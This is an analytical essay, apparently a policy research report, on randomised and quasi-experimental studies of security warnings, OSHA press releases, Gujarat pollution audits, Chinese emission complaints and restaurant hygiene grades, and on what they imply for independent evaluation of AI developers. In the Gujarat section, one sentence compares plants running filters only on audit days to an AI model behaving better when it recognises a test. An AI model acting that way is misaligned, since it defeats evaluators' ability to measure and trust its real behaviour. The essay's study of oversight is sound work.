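This trial had no group that received only a private email. A master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Private and Public Information Disclosure to Improve Cybersecurity* (Tuttobene, 2018), included one but was not properly randomised. It studied 99 networks that lacked a filter against forged sender addresses, and assigned whole countries to no warning, a private warning, or a private warning plus publicity. None of the 32 unwarned networks installed a filter, compared with 4 of the 30 warned privately and 6 of the 37 whose failings were also publicised. These numbers are far too small to show whether publicity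 helped. Somebody also posted the study's public website to a forum for network operators in one of the private-warning countries, so the two warning groups were not fully separate.

### Warnings about Heartbleed

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers steal secret keys from servers. The news spread worldwide, and many operators installed the corrected software, or *patch*, within days. Three weeks later, researchers scanned the internet and still found more than half a million vulnerable machines. They excluded devices that their owners probably could not patch and looked up the complaints address for each remaining network, which gave them about 4,600 contacts.

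They split the contacts at random and, on 28 April, emailed one half a list of vulnerable servers and a link to instructions. The other half received the same email on 7 May, so it served as a comparison group for nine days.

| Contacts that had begun patching | Already notified | Not yet notified |
|---|---|---|
| After one day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the emails had raised the rate by 12.7 percentage points, a 47% increase over the group still waiting. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited their emails with the whole 39.5%, about two-thirds of which would have happened anyway.

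Staggering the emails meant that everyone eventually got a warning, but it left no unwarned group for comparison. In both halves, about 57% of contacts eventually began patching. The experiment therefore shows that the warning made operators act sooner, but cannot show whether it made more of them act at all. The measure is also generous, because a contact counted as having begun once it had patched a single server on its list.

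Seventeen operators answered a survey afterwards, and all of them had known about Heartbleed before the email came. Their most common explanations were that they did not control the affected servers or that their own scans had missed them. For at least the second group, the useful part of the warning was probably its list of affected servers.

Patching did not remove all of the danger, since an attacker might already have copied a server's secret key. A study that measured only patching would have missed this remaining risk. In the month after the flaw became public, operators patched 73% of the vulnerable servers in the researchers' sample of popular sites, but only about 10% of vulnerable sites replaced the certificates that prove their identity. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

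### Who sends the warning and how

Later experiments varied the message itself. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) reported the largest effects in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They found 4,754 German websites that used Google's visitor-tracking service without switching on a privacy setting that German authorities consider compulsory. They randomly varied whether the owner got a letter or an email, whether the sender was a private citizen, a computer science group or a law group, and whether the message mentioned privacy, breaking the law, or both breaking the law and the possible fine. Of the owners they contacted, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of those they did not contact.

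The weakest version, an email from computer scientists about privacy, achieved 33.9%. The strongest, a letter from the law group about legal compliance, achieved 76.3%. With 18 versions, the highest score was probably partly luck. The team also mistakenly mentioned fines in every reminder letter from the law group. Still, neither problem could account for the whole gap of more than 40 points.

Other findings on wording and sender conflict. Maass and colleagues cite several experiments in which fuller messages led to more repairs, whereas *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports that sending a letter helped but describing a possible attack did not. According to *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021), the sender mattered considerably in one experiment and only slightly in several others. Reminders had a small effect in one study and none in another.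 Many emails never arrive, and in some campaigns more than half bounced.

Private warnings worked for Heartbleed and for the German websites, but not for spam. One plausible explanation is that recipients are more likely to act when inaction could hurt them. An unpatched server exposes its operator's own secrets, and the German owners risked a fine, whereas spam mostly harms strangers, so a private email about it gives the recipient no new reason to act. Tuttobene's results count slightly against this explanation, because forged addresses also mostly harm strangers, yet a few privately warned networks still installed the filter. The experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to settle the matter.

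### Which conditions AI developers meet

These experiments are credible partly because they covered so many organisations. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, too few for random assignment to reliably produce similar groups, but far more businesses build products on those models. Researchers could randomise warnings among, say, a thousand firms whose customer-service chatbots give out private data, much as Maass and colleagues did with website owners.

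AI companies only partly meet the second condition, that outsiders can measure the outcome without help. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same questions before and after a warning. But someone has to judge whether the chatbot's medical advice is dangerous, and the advice may change each time, whereas a server either has the Heartbleed flaw or does not. Outsiders also cannot see how a company guards its unreleased models or whether it runs the tests it has promised.

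The third condition is a comparison group created by chance. The main obstacle is that auditors choose their own targets. An audit group that can test only a few products at a time could choose the order by lottery instead and, as with the Heartbleed warnings, still reach all of them eventually.

Two other features of the security experiments would be hard to reproduce with AI companies. First, a website owner who gets a letter seldom knows who else got one. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* warns that recipients who discover an experiment may change their behaviour and invalidate it, and AI companies would soon discover one because they follow published audits of their rivals closely. Second, a website operator can change a password or install a patch in an afternoon. An AI company may need months to retrain a model, and by then the companies still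 waiting for their audit may have released new models.

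## Press releases about workplace safety violations in the United States

The experiments on spam and insecure websites mostly followed the organisations that received a warning or appeared on a public list. Publicity can also affect how organisations it doesn't mention behave. The economist Matthew Johnson measured this effect in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), using press releases from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

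OSHA inspects workplaces and fines employers for hazards such as missing guardrails. Each year, OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they regulate. Johnson (2017), an earlier draft of the study, describes how the agency tried to increase the effect of each inspection. In May 2009, its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. The releases named the employer, listed the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA's head at the time called the policy "regulation by shaming".

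### Just above and just below the cut-off

Employers with huge fines differ from other employers in many ways, so comparing employers named in press releases with those not named would mostly compare dangerous workplaces with safer ones. Johnson instead used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. His data included 371 inspections with penalties up to $10,000 above the cut-off and 815 with penalties up to $10,000 below it.

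The two groups looked much alike. Johnson found no clear jump at the cut-off in how often OSHA had inspected the workplace before, how many violations it had found, whether a union was present, or whether a complaint or accident had prompted the visit. Employers could not easily choose their side of the cut-off because OSHA never announced it. Penalties also did not bunch on either side, as they might have if inspectors had raised some above the cut-off to punish employers they disliked.

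Regional offices followed the rule loosely. In the main analysis, crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, so comparing cases above and below it greatly understates the effect of a release.

Johnson then looked at *peers*, meaning other workplaces in the same broad sector within 5 km of the fined one, and counted the violations that OSHA found there over the next three years. Near employers with penalties below the cut-off, inspectors found an average of 2.3 violations per visit. Crossing the cut-off lowered the number by 0.40. To get the effect of a release itself, he divided by the increase in the chance of one:

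−0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ −1.7 violations per inspection,

or a fall of 73%. The division is legitimate only if crossing the line affects peers through the press release and nothing else. One check supports this. Before 2009, two OSHA regions already used the $40,000 cut-off and most others did not, and peers' violations dropped at that amount only in the two regions that used it.

The effect was smaller over wider areas.

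| Peers within | Average violations, penalty below cut-off | Estimated effect of a release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.3 | −1.68 | −73% |
| 10 km | 2.3 | −0.84 | −37% |
| 25 km | 2.2 | −0.81 | −37% |
| 50 km | 2.2 | −0.66 | −30% |

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 5 km figure runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is more than the 2.3 violations that could have been prevented. The evidence that press releases reduced violations is much stronger than the evidence that they reduced them by 73%.

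Another worry is that OSHA records violations only where it inspects. If a release changed which workplaces had accidents or complaints, it would also change which ones inspectors visited. Johnson repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties at peers fell by about 43%, compared with 45% for all inspections, but the estimate for planned inspections was less precise and not quite statistically significant.

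The evidence on injuries is weaker. In the 2017 draft, areas around a penalty just above the cut-off had 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a death or by several workers going to hospital, 47% below the average for the other areas. This comparison is diluted because crossing the cut-off only increased the chance of a release. Dividing the 0.13 by that increase, as before, implies that each release prevented more than half a serious accident in areas that averaged fewer than 0.3. The true effect must be smaller, unless releases happened to go out in unusually dangerous places.

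### The comparison with 210 inspections

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. His tables allow a rough reconstruction. OSHA carried out about 340 inspections of same-sector workplaces within 50 km of each penalty, and a release cut violations at them by 30%. Earlier research had estimated that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%. With the higher figure,

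340 × 30% ÷ 48% ≈ 210.

With the lower benchmark, the estimate would be above 350. The 2017 draft gave the figure as "at least 40" because it counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 km. The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of distance and benchmark. Each press release also has to report the findings of an inspection, so OSHA could not replace inspections with press releases.

### When the comparison group has read the news

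The 73% and 210 figures are both for workplaces that no press release named. The evidence is weaker for the workplaces that were named. Across 468 later inspections, workplaces with penalties above the cut-off had 1.4 fewer violations than those below it. When Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.64 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

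This pattern makes it harder to evaluate publicity by comparing named companies with unnamed ones, because when OSHA names one factory, the other factories in town may read about it.

| Invented figures | Violations before | Violations after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named factory | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Each unnamed factory in the same town | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Each similar factory in a distant town that never saw the news | 5 | 4 | −1 |

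The distant town shows the background trend, a fall of 1. The release therefore prevented 3 violations at the named factory and 2 at each of its neighbours. A difference-in-differences study that used the neighbours as its comparison group would calculate −4 − (−3) = −1 and miss two-thirds of the effect on the named factory. Had the neighbours improved by 4 as well, it would have found no effect at all. In general, such a study estimates

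effect on the named − effect on the comparison group.

It also leaves out the improvement at the neighbouring factories. If there are 20 neighbours, the release prevented 43 violations, including 40 at those neighbours, which the study assumed the release had not affected.

Johnson avoided this by comparing the neighbours of employers just above the cut-off with the neighbours of employers just below it. Some workplaces were near both kinds of employer, which could blur the comparison. This overlap did not create the result, since the diluted estimate was −0.40 in the main analysis, −0.35 when he kept only each workplace's first large nearby penalty, and −0.78 when he kept only the largest.

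News of an AI audit reaches the whole industry at once, so an AI company that the audit doesn't name is likely to resemble a workplace near the one named in a press release, rather than one in a distant town. When auditors named several competing makers of face-analysis software in 2018, there was no similar company out of reach of the news to compare them with.

### Inspections chosen at random

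Johnson's design isolates the added effect of publicity, because employers on both sides of the cut-off were inspected and fined nearly the same amount. It therefore cannot show the effect of the inspection itself, which random inspections make it possible to measure.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected ones, each matched to an inspected firm in the same industry and region that was as close as possible in size. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

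The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' safety logs. Levine explained to a congressional subcommittee that inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to raise the injury rate. After OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars in the late 1980s for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled.

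Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected firms, and their injury claims cost 26% less. The reduction seemed to last at least five years. The study found no sign that inspections hurt business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimated effect on sales ranged from an 8.4% loss to an 8.8% gain, which is too imprecise to show whether inspections raised or lowered sales.

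The study falls a little short of a randomised trial. The state drew firms by lot, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they chose comparison firms by matching. The comparison group might therefore include firms that the lottery had picked but inspectors had skipped. For this reason, a US Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence "moderate".

OSHA used a lottery to choose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect, and researchers followed 13,251 of these workplaces from 2001 to 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). This figure understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth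 of the chosen workplaces and inspected 24% of those not chosen within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

*Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used the same lottery to test whether an inspection affects injuries at other workplaces. It found no detectable effect at other firms in the same area and industry. At other sites of the same company, the rate of serious injuries fell by 2.2% across the country and by 7.7% within the same OSHA region.

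The choice of a valid comparison group therefore depends on who hears about the intervention. A sister plant is a poor comparison even when an inspection gets no press. A neighbouring firm is probably a fair comparison in that case, but not after a press release. The California study matched firms by region and industry, which would have been a mistake if the state had publicised its inspections. It included only single-site firms, so sister plants could not distort the result.

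### Why unnamed employers responded

Press releases may well have worked partly by teaching managers that OSHA was active and what it was looking for. If so, managers should have fixed the kinds of violation that the release described. Johnson split peers' violations into those that inspectors had also found at the fined workplace and all others. Each kind fell by 0.22 per inspection, which he takes as evidence against learning about OSHA's priorities. But the first kind was rarer to begin with (0.87 per inspection against 1.45), so it fell by 25% and the other kind by 15%. The 2017 draft also found no effect on workplaces in other sectors, which fits the idea that managers were learning things relevant to their own industry.

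Johnson also argues against this explanation by pointing out that the named employers improved too, although they already knew all about OSHA's enforcement. This argument would be persuasive if their improvement were less uncertain.

He favours worker pressure as the explanation. Employees who read that a nearby firm is dangerous may demand safer conditions or leave, and they can press harder where unions are strong. In counties with above-average union presence, a release reduced violations at peers within 10 km by 1.77 per inspection, while the estimate for other counties was almost exactly zero. Similarly, a release reduced violations by 1.69 in states without "right-to-work" laws, which let employees refuse to pay union dues and so weaken unions, but there was no reduction in states with these laws. Both differences are just large enough to be statistically significant. However, union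 strength was not randomly assigned. States with right-to-work laws also tend to have other policies that favour employers, and any of these might explain the pattern.

Later work supports a role for workers but makes that role harder to separate from fear of enforcement. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied 554 OSHA press releases and found that workers sent the agency more tips afterwards, especially where the law protected employees better. The tips led to more inspections, so managers who worry about how employees will react to the news may mainly fear that employees will call OSHA.

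Of the possible explanations, fear for the firm's reputation with customers or the wider public has the least direct support. Releases had larger estimated effects where the main local newspaper was small, and small papers were more likely to print the story. This suggests that news coverage mattered, but it doesn't show which readers accounted for the effect, because workers, customers and rival managers all read the same paper.

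### Challenges to the findings and the policy

Johnson's data and code are public, but no independent replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared. In *'Regulation by Shaming'*, the trade magazine Safety+Health reported that Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubted that releases have any lasting effect. Johnson's estimates do not show the effect fading. The diluted reduction was 0.42 violations in the first six months and 0.50 in the third year, although neither figure is precise on its own.

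Employers object that publicity can punish a firm for a violation it did not commit. The Labor Department, which runs OSHA, later stopped announcing initial accusations, partly because releases stayed online after the citations behind them were reversed. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, employers who had already suffered bad press were also less willing to settle. Johnson's estimates do not include these drawbacks.

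The policy has also changed between administrations. The construction magazine ENR reported that OSHA stopped announcing enforcement against construction companies when the administration changed in January 2017. By February 2026, OSHA was again naming employers it had cited. A rise in peers' violations during periods without announcements would support Johnson's result, but a new administration also changes how often and how strictly OSHA inspects.

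## Randomised trials of factory audits and public complaints

Oversight can distort the records used to judge it. Workplace inspections, for example, can lead employers to log more of their injuries. This distortion can be large enough to make an improvement look like a decline. When researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors, the factories polluted less, but the audit reports showed more pollution.

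Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false readings, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. For the fee they received, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

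For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

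Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of the comparison plants. The researchers could then check auditors' readings against independent ones in both groups.

### Audit reports and repeat measurements

Auditors in the comparison group reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

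The next table gives the share of readings within the legal limit for all the pollutants. The percentages follow from the regression estimates in the paper by Duflo and colleagues.

| Readings within the limit | According to auditors | According to repeat measurements | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that paid their own auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Plants with assigned, centrally paid auditors | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

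The reform removed about 80% of the false passes. Anyone who had only the audit reports would have made two mistakes. They would have thought that ordinary plants met the limits about 85% of the time, when the true figure was about 56%. They would also have concluded that the reform lowered compliance by almost 18 percentage points. The apparent effect is the sum of two changes:

apparent effect = real change in compliance + change in false passes

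−17.6 = 5.8 − 23.4.

A before-and-after comparison of the treated plants would also have been misleading. Their reported pollution fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) when the accuracy bonus began. This was probably because the bonus made the auditors more accurate, not because the plants suddenly became dirtier.

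Advance notice could explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges', but it does not seem to explain all of it. Auditors arranged their visits in advance and the colleges did not, so plants could have run their filters only on audit days, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. But the treated plants also knew when their auditors were coming, and few false passes remained among them. Running the filters for the audit also would not explain why so many reported readings fell just below the limit.

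The reform also didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Several audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treated plant than at a plant that was paying it.

### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at 408 of the plants, whether or not they had filed audit reports. This mattered because around 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been among them.

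Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at comparison plants, although it was 0.10 higher in the audit reports. Most of the actual reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very dirty comparison plants, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They considered the extreme readings genuine because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

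The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points in this survey, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts, and many remained over the limit, so a study that counted only passes and failures would have missed most of the improvement, even with perfect measurements. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator punished large violations more often. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit.

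Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which part mattered most. They argue that the parts depended on each other, because a plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, whoever pays, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but every treated plant's auditor became eligible at the same time, so this evidence does not come from randomisation.

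### Extra inspections that did little

Alongside the audit trial, the same team tested whether the regulator's own inspectors would achieve more by visiting more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team doubled the inspection rate for a treated group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

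The researchers' explanation is that the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the extra visits than on the regulator's usual ones. The pattern of penalties in the audit trial fits this explanation, since an inspector who finds a plant slightly over the limit will probably do little about it.

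Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the regulator chooses plants and how plants respond, to estimate what better-targeted visits would have achieved. In the model, inspecting plants the regulator chooses cuts pollution three times as much as inspecting the same number at random. The experiment supplied key numbers for the model, but nobody randomly assigned plants to the two ways of choosing targets, so the threefold difference depends on the model's assumptions. They also found that the regulator knew too little about which plants polluted most, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

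Randomisation therefore gave a credible answer to a narrower question than whether inspections work. If auditors chose AI products at random, they too would spend much of their time on products with few serious faults, and a small average effect would not show that audits of the worst products are useless. The US workplace safety agency's lottery partly avoided this problem because it drew only from workplaces with very high injury rates.

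### Complaints in private and in public

A much larger trial in China tested complaints about pollution that the authorities could already see. The government requires 24,620 major polluting plants to run monitors that publish emissions readings every hour. Local regulators have these data but often do not act on them, partly because local politicians want factories to keep producing. In 2019, more than a third of the plants broke an emissions limit at least once.

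Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly divided the plants into three groups before the trial began in May 2020. When a plant in the first group broke a limit, the researchers did nothing. For the second group, volunteers complained privately, either to the regulator through its website, hotline or direct messages, or to the company by phone. For the third, they posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. Private and public complaints had essentially the same content. Graduate students who did not know each plant's group first checked every apparent violation and confirmed 5,366 of 12,596. Many of the rest came from faulty readings or monitors that kept running after production had stopped.

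The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints over eight months. The table compares each group with the plants about which they made none.

| Change relative to no complaint | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on a given day | −24% | −62% |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration in chimney gas | −4% (could be chance) | −12% |
| Organic pollution in waste water | −1% (could be chance) | −4% (weak evidence) |

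These results include a direct test of public against private contact, unlike the published results of the American spam experiment. Public complaints reduced violations significantly more than private ones. It made no clear difference whether a private complaint went to the company or the regulator, or which private channel the volunteers used.

Most of the reduction in violations came from firms that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the trial. These firms were likely to improve anyway, through regression to the mean. Among recent violators that received no complaints from the volunteers, the daily chance of a violation fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to firms with clean records. Public complaints lowered it by about another 3 points. A campaigner who complained about recent violators and credited the complaints with all of the improvement would therefore have claimed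 nearly twice the true effect.

The sulphur dioxide results are harder to explain. Public complaints reduced concentrations by a similar amount at firms with clean recent records. Yet volunteers complained only after a violation, and about 90% of all the firms had no confirmed violation during the trial. Some of the previously clean firms may have broken a limit for the first time and then cut their emissions, but it is surprising that so few complaints could lower the average so much.

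Publicity seems to have worked mainly by putting pressure on regulators. The researchers paid a marketing firm to add about ten likes and shares to each of a random half of the public posts. The other posts averaged less than one. Regulators replied to 16% of the ordinary posts and about 22% of the promoted ones, and were over 60% more likely to report an inspection or audit of the plant when the post was promoted. Officials had told the researchers that public anger could end their careers if it led to protests. Threatening privately to take the complaint to higher officials had no clear effect. Regulators elsewhere who have less to fear from protests, or no power to punish, might respond much less to extra likes and shares.

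### Testing for spillover

The complaints might only have shifted pollution from some firms to others, if regulators sent their few inspectors to the firms that attracted complaints and left other firms to pollute more freely. Or the other firms might have seen the complaints and cut their pollution too.

Buntaine and colleagues therefore also randomised how many firms were open to complaints in each area. In 60% of China's prefectures (administrative areas usually centred on a city), 95% of the monitored firms were in one of the complaint groups. In the other 40% of prefectures, 70% were. The effect of this extra intensity on firms outside the complaint groups is

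average outcome of untreated firms in 95% areas − average outcome of untreated firms in 70% areas.

For violations, this difference was close to zero. Among firms in the complaint groups, violations were about 20% lower in the 95% areas, and public air-quality stations there recorded about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide. The evidence for both differences is weak. The results give no sign that regulators simply moved their attention from one firm to another, but the estimate for untreated firms is imprecise because only one in twenty firms in the 95% areas was untreated. The study also had no areas without complaints, so it could not detect spillover that was equally strong in both kinds of area.

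The air-quality stations also helped rule out cheating, because the polluting firms could not influence the stations' readings. Outside teams approved by the government had installed the factories' own monitors, and cameras watched the equipment. The researchers found that complaints did not increase the number of missing hours or suspiciously low readings.

### Who pays for AI evaluations and who checks them

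Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from the companies that build them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe the testing of a new model. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The paper covers only disclosed evaluators and funding, so other financial ties may exist.

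A developer that tests its own AI system has even more control than a Gujarat plant had, because the plant had to hire an outside auditor. That is a reason to check AI evaluations, but not evidence that they are as inaccurate as the Gujarat audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a small market can encourage honesty because each auditor has more of a reputation to lose, though they doubt that reputation is enough without oversight. AI evaluation is also a small market. Brundage and colleagues describe a few specialised private evaluators and government agencies working with a few developers that take part voluntarily.

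The mapping can show who pays, but not how often a paid evaluator rates a model too favourably. To measure that, someone else would have to repeat the same tests on the same version of the model, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. Repeating a random fifth of the 519 evaluations would add about 100 tests to the work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25% for third-party replication of evaluations, because OpenAI promised to work with outsiders only when it judged that a model needed deeper testing. Many outsiders could not repeat the full work anyway. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems.

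Unreported results can also mislead. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports from developers and 248 outside sources, and found the developers' reporting on social impacts sparse and often superficial. If companies leave out the tests on which their models do badly, the published average will be too favourable even when every published result is accurate. The audit reports in Gujarat similarly left out plants that filed nothing.

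New laws may increase the number of outside audits without changing who chooses the auditor. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law. Similarly, plants in the original Gujarat system had to hire an independent auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund instead. The Gujarat trial combined a central pool with random assignment of auditors and repeat measurements, so it does not show what a common fund would achieve without them.

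If such a reform made AI evaluations more accurate, the first sign might be a rise in reported failures. To tell whether the models had changed or only the reports, evaluators whose pay and methods had stayed the same would need to retest models from before and after the reform.

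## Restaurant hygiene grades and the re-analysis of their effect

In the Gujarat trial, outsiders could detect false audit reports by repeating the measurements. Restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County had no such check when the county began to publicise them. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors already scored each restaurant out of 100. Under the new rule they also issued a card for the window, showing an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70.

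*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised hygiene scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Few studies of disclosure had found such a large benefit. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019), and supporters cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates that paper identified.

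Ho and colleagues had believed the result. They used it to plan a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, but found that hospital admissions fluctuate too much for a trial to detect even a 20% effect reliably. They went back to the Los Angeles data to find out why the effect had been so clear there.

### How Jin and Leslie measured the effect

The county's rule applied directly only outside its 88 cities, each of which could decide whether and when to adopt it. The share of restaurants required to display the card rose from under 5% in early 1998 to 80% by the end of the year. In cities that had not adopted the rule, inspectors still issued cards but owners could choose whether to show them, so Jin and Leslie could compare compulsory and voluntary display. They found no sign that the kinds of restaurant in a city affected when it adopted the rule.

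The staggered adoption could not show how the grades themselves affected scores, because inspectors issued a card after every inspection from January 1998 onwards. Jin and Leslie therefore had to compare scores before and after, and the county had changed its scoring rules twice in the same period. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90. Jin and Leslie attributed 8.1 points to a rule change in July 1997, which removed the inspector's overall impression from the score, and 2.3 points to another in March 1998. That left 4.4 points for compulsory grades (3.3 where display was voluntary):

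8.1 + 2.3 + 4.4 = 14.8.

A change in how inspections were scored therefore accounted for about 70% of the rise. The baseline under the July 1997 rules also lasted only six and a half months, and scores dipped near the end of it, presumably because the television report had made inspectors stricter. Grades would look more effective compared with that dip than with an ordinary period.

To measure the effect on illness, Jin and Leslie used hospital records from all of California for 1995 to 1999. They compared food-related admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of the state, and with admissions for digestive disorders that do not come from food. In 1998, food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California, while other digestive admissions in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%. Using a statistical model, they estimated that compulsory grades reduced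 food-related admissions by 20% and voluntary display reduced them by 13%. They also found that sales at A-grade restaurants rose by 5.7% under compulsory display, which gave owners a reason to care about the grade.

However, Los Angeles hospitals admitted only 309 to 431 people a year for these illnesses, so a 20% reduction is roughly 80 people. One outbreak can easily change admissions by that much. In 2014, for example, salmonella linked to a single poultry producer put about 186 Californians in hospital.

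### The outbreak before the grades

Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. They also collected the reports that doctors and laboratories must file on certain food-borne diseases, from 1990 to 2015 for the main ones and from 1964 for salmonella. These reports include many more cases than the hospital records. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles had about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed salmonella infections a year but only 213 hospital admissions for it.

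The longer records revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It peaked in Southern California around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data began. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and infections fell. Northern California had seen no overall increase. Los Angeles therefore started from an abnormally high baseline, while much of its comparison group did not, and illness would probably have fallen faster in Los Angeles even without grades. (This resembles regression to the mean, except that the high starting point came from contaminated eggs rather than chance.)

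Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

From 1997 to 1999 the rate fell by 8.2 in Los Angeles and by 9.3 in Orange County. The difference-in-differences estimate is −8.2 − (−9.3) = +1.1, so Los Angeles, the county with grades, did slightly worse.

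Ho and colleagues also ran a *placebo test*, which applies the same calculation to places where the intervention never happened. They reran Jin and Leslie's model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. The model estimated that these imaginary grades led to reductions of about 27% and 24% in the first two years, almost exactly the same as its estimates for the real grades in Los Angeles.

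### An error in the model

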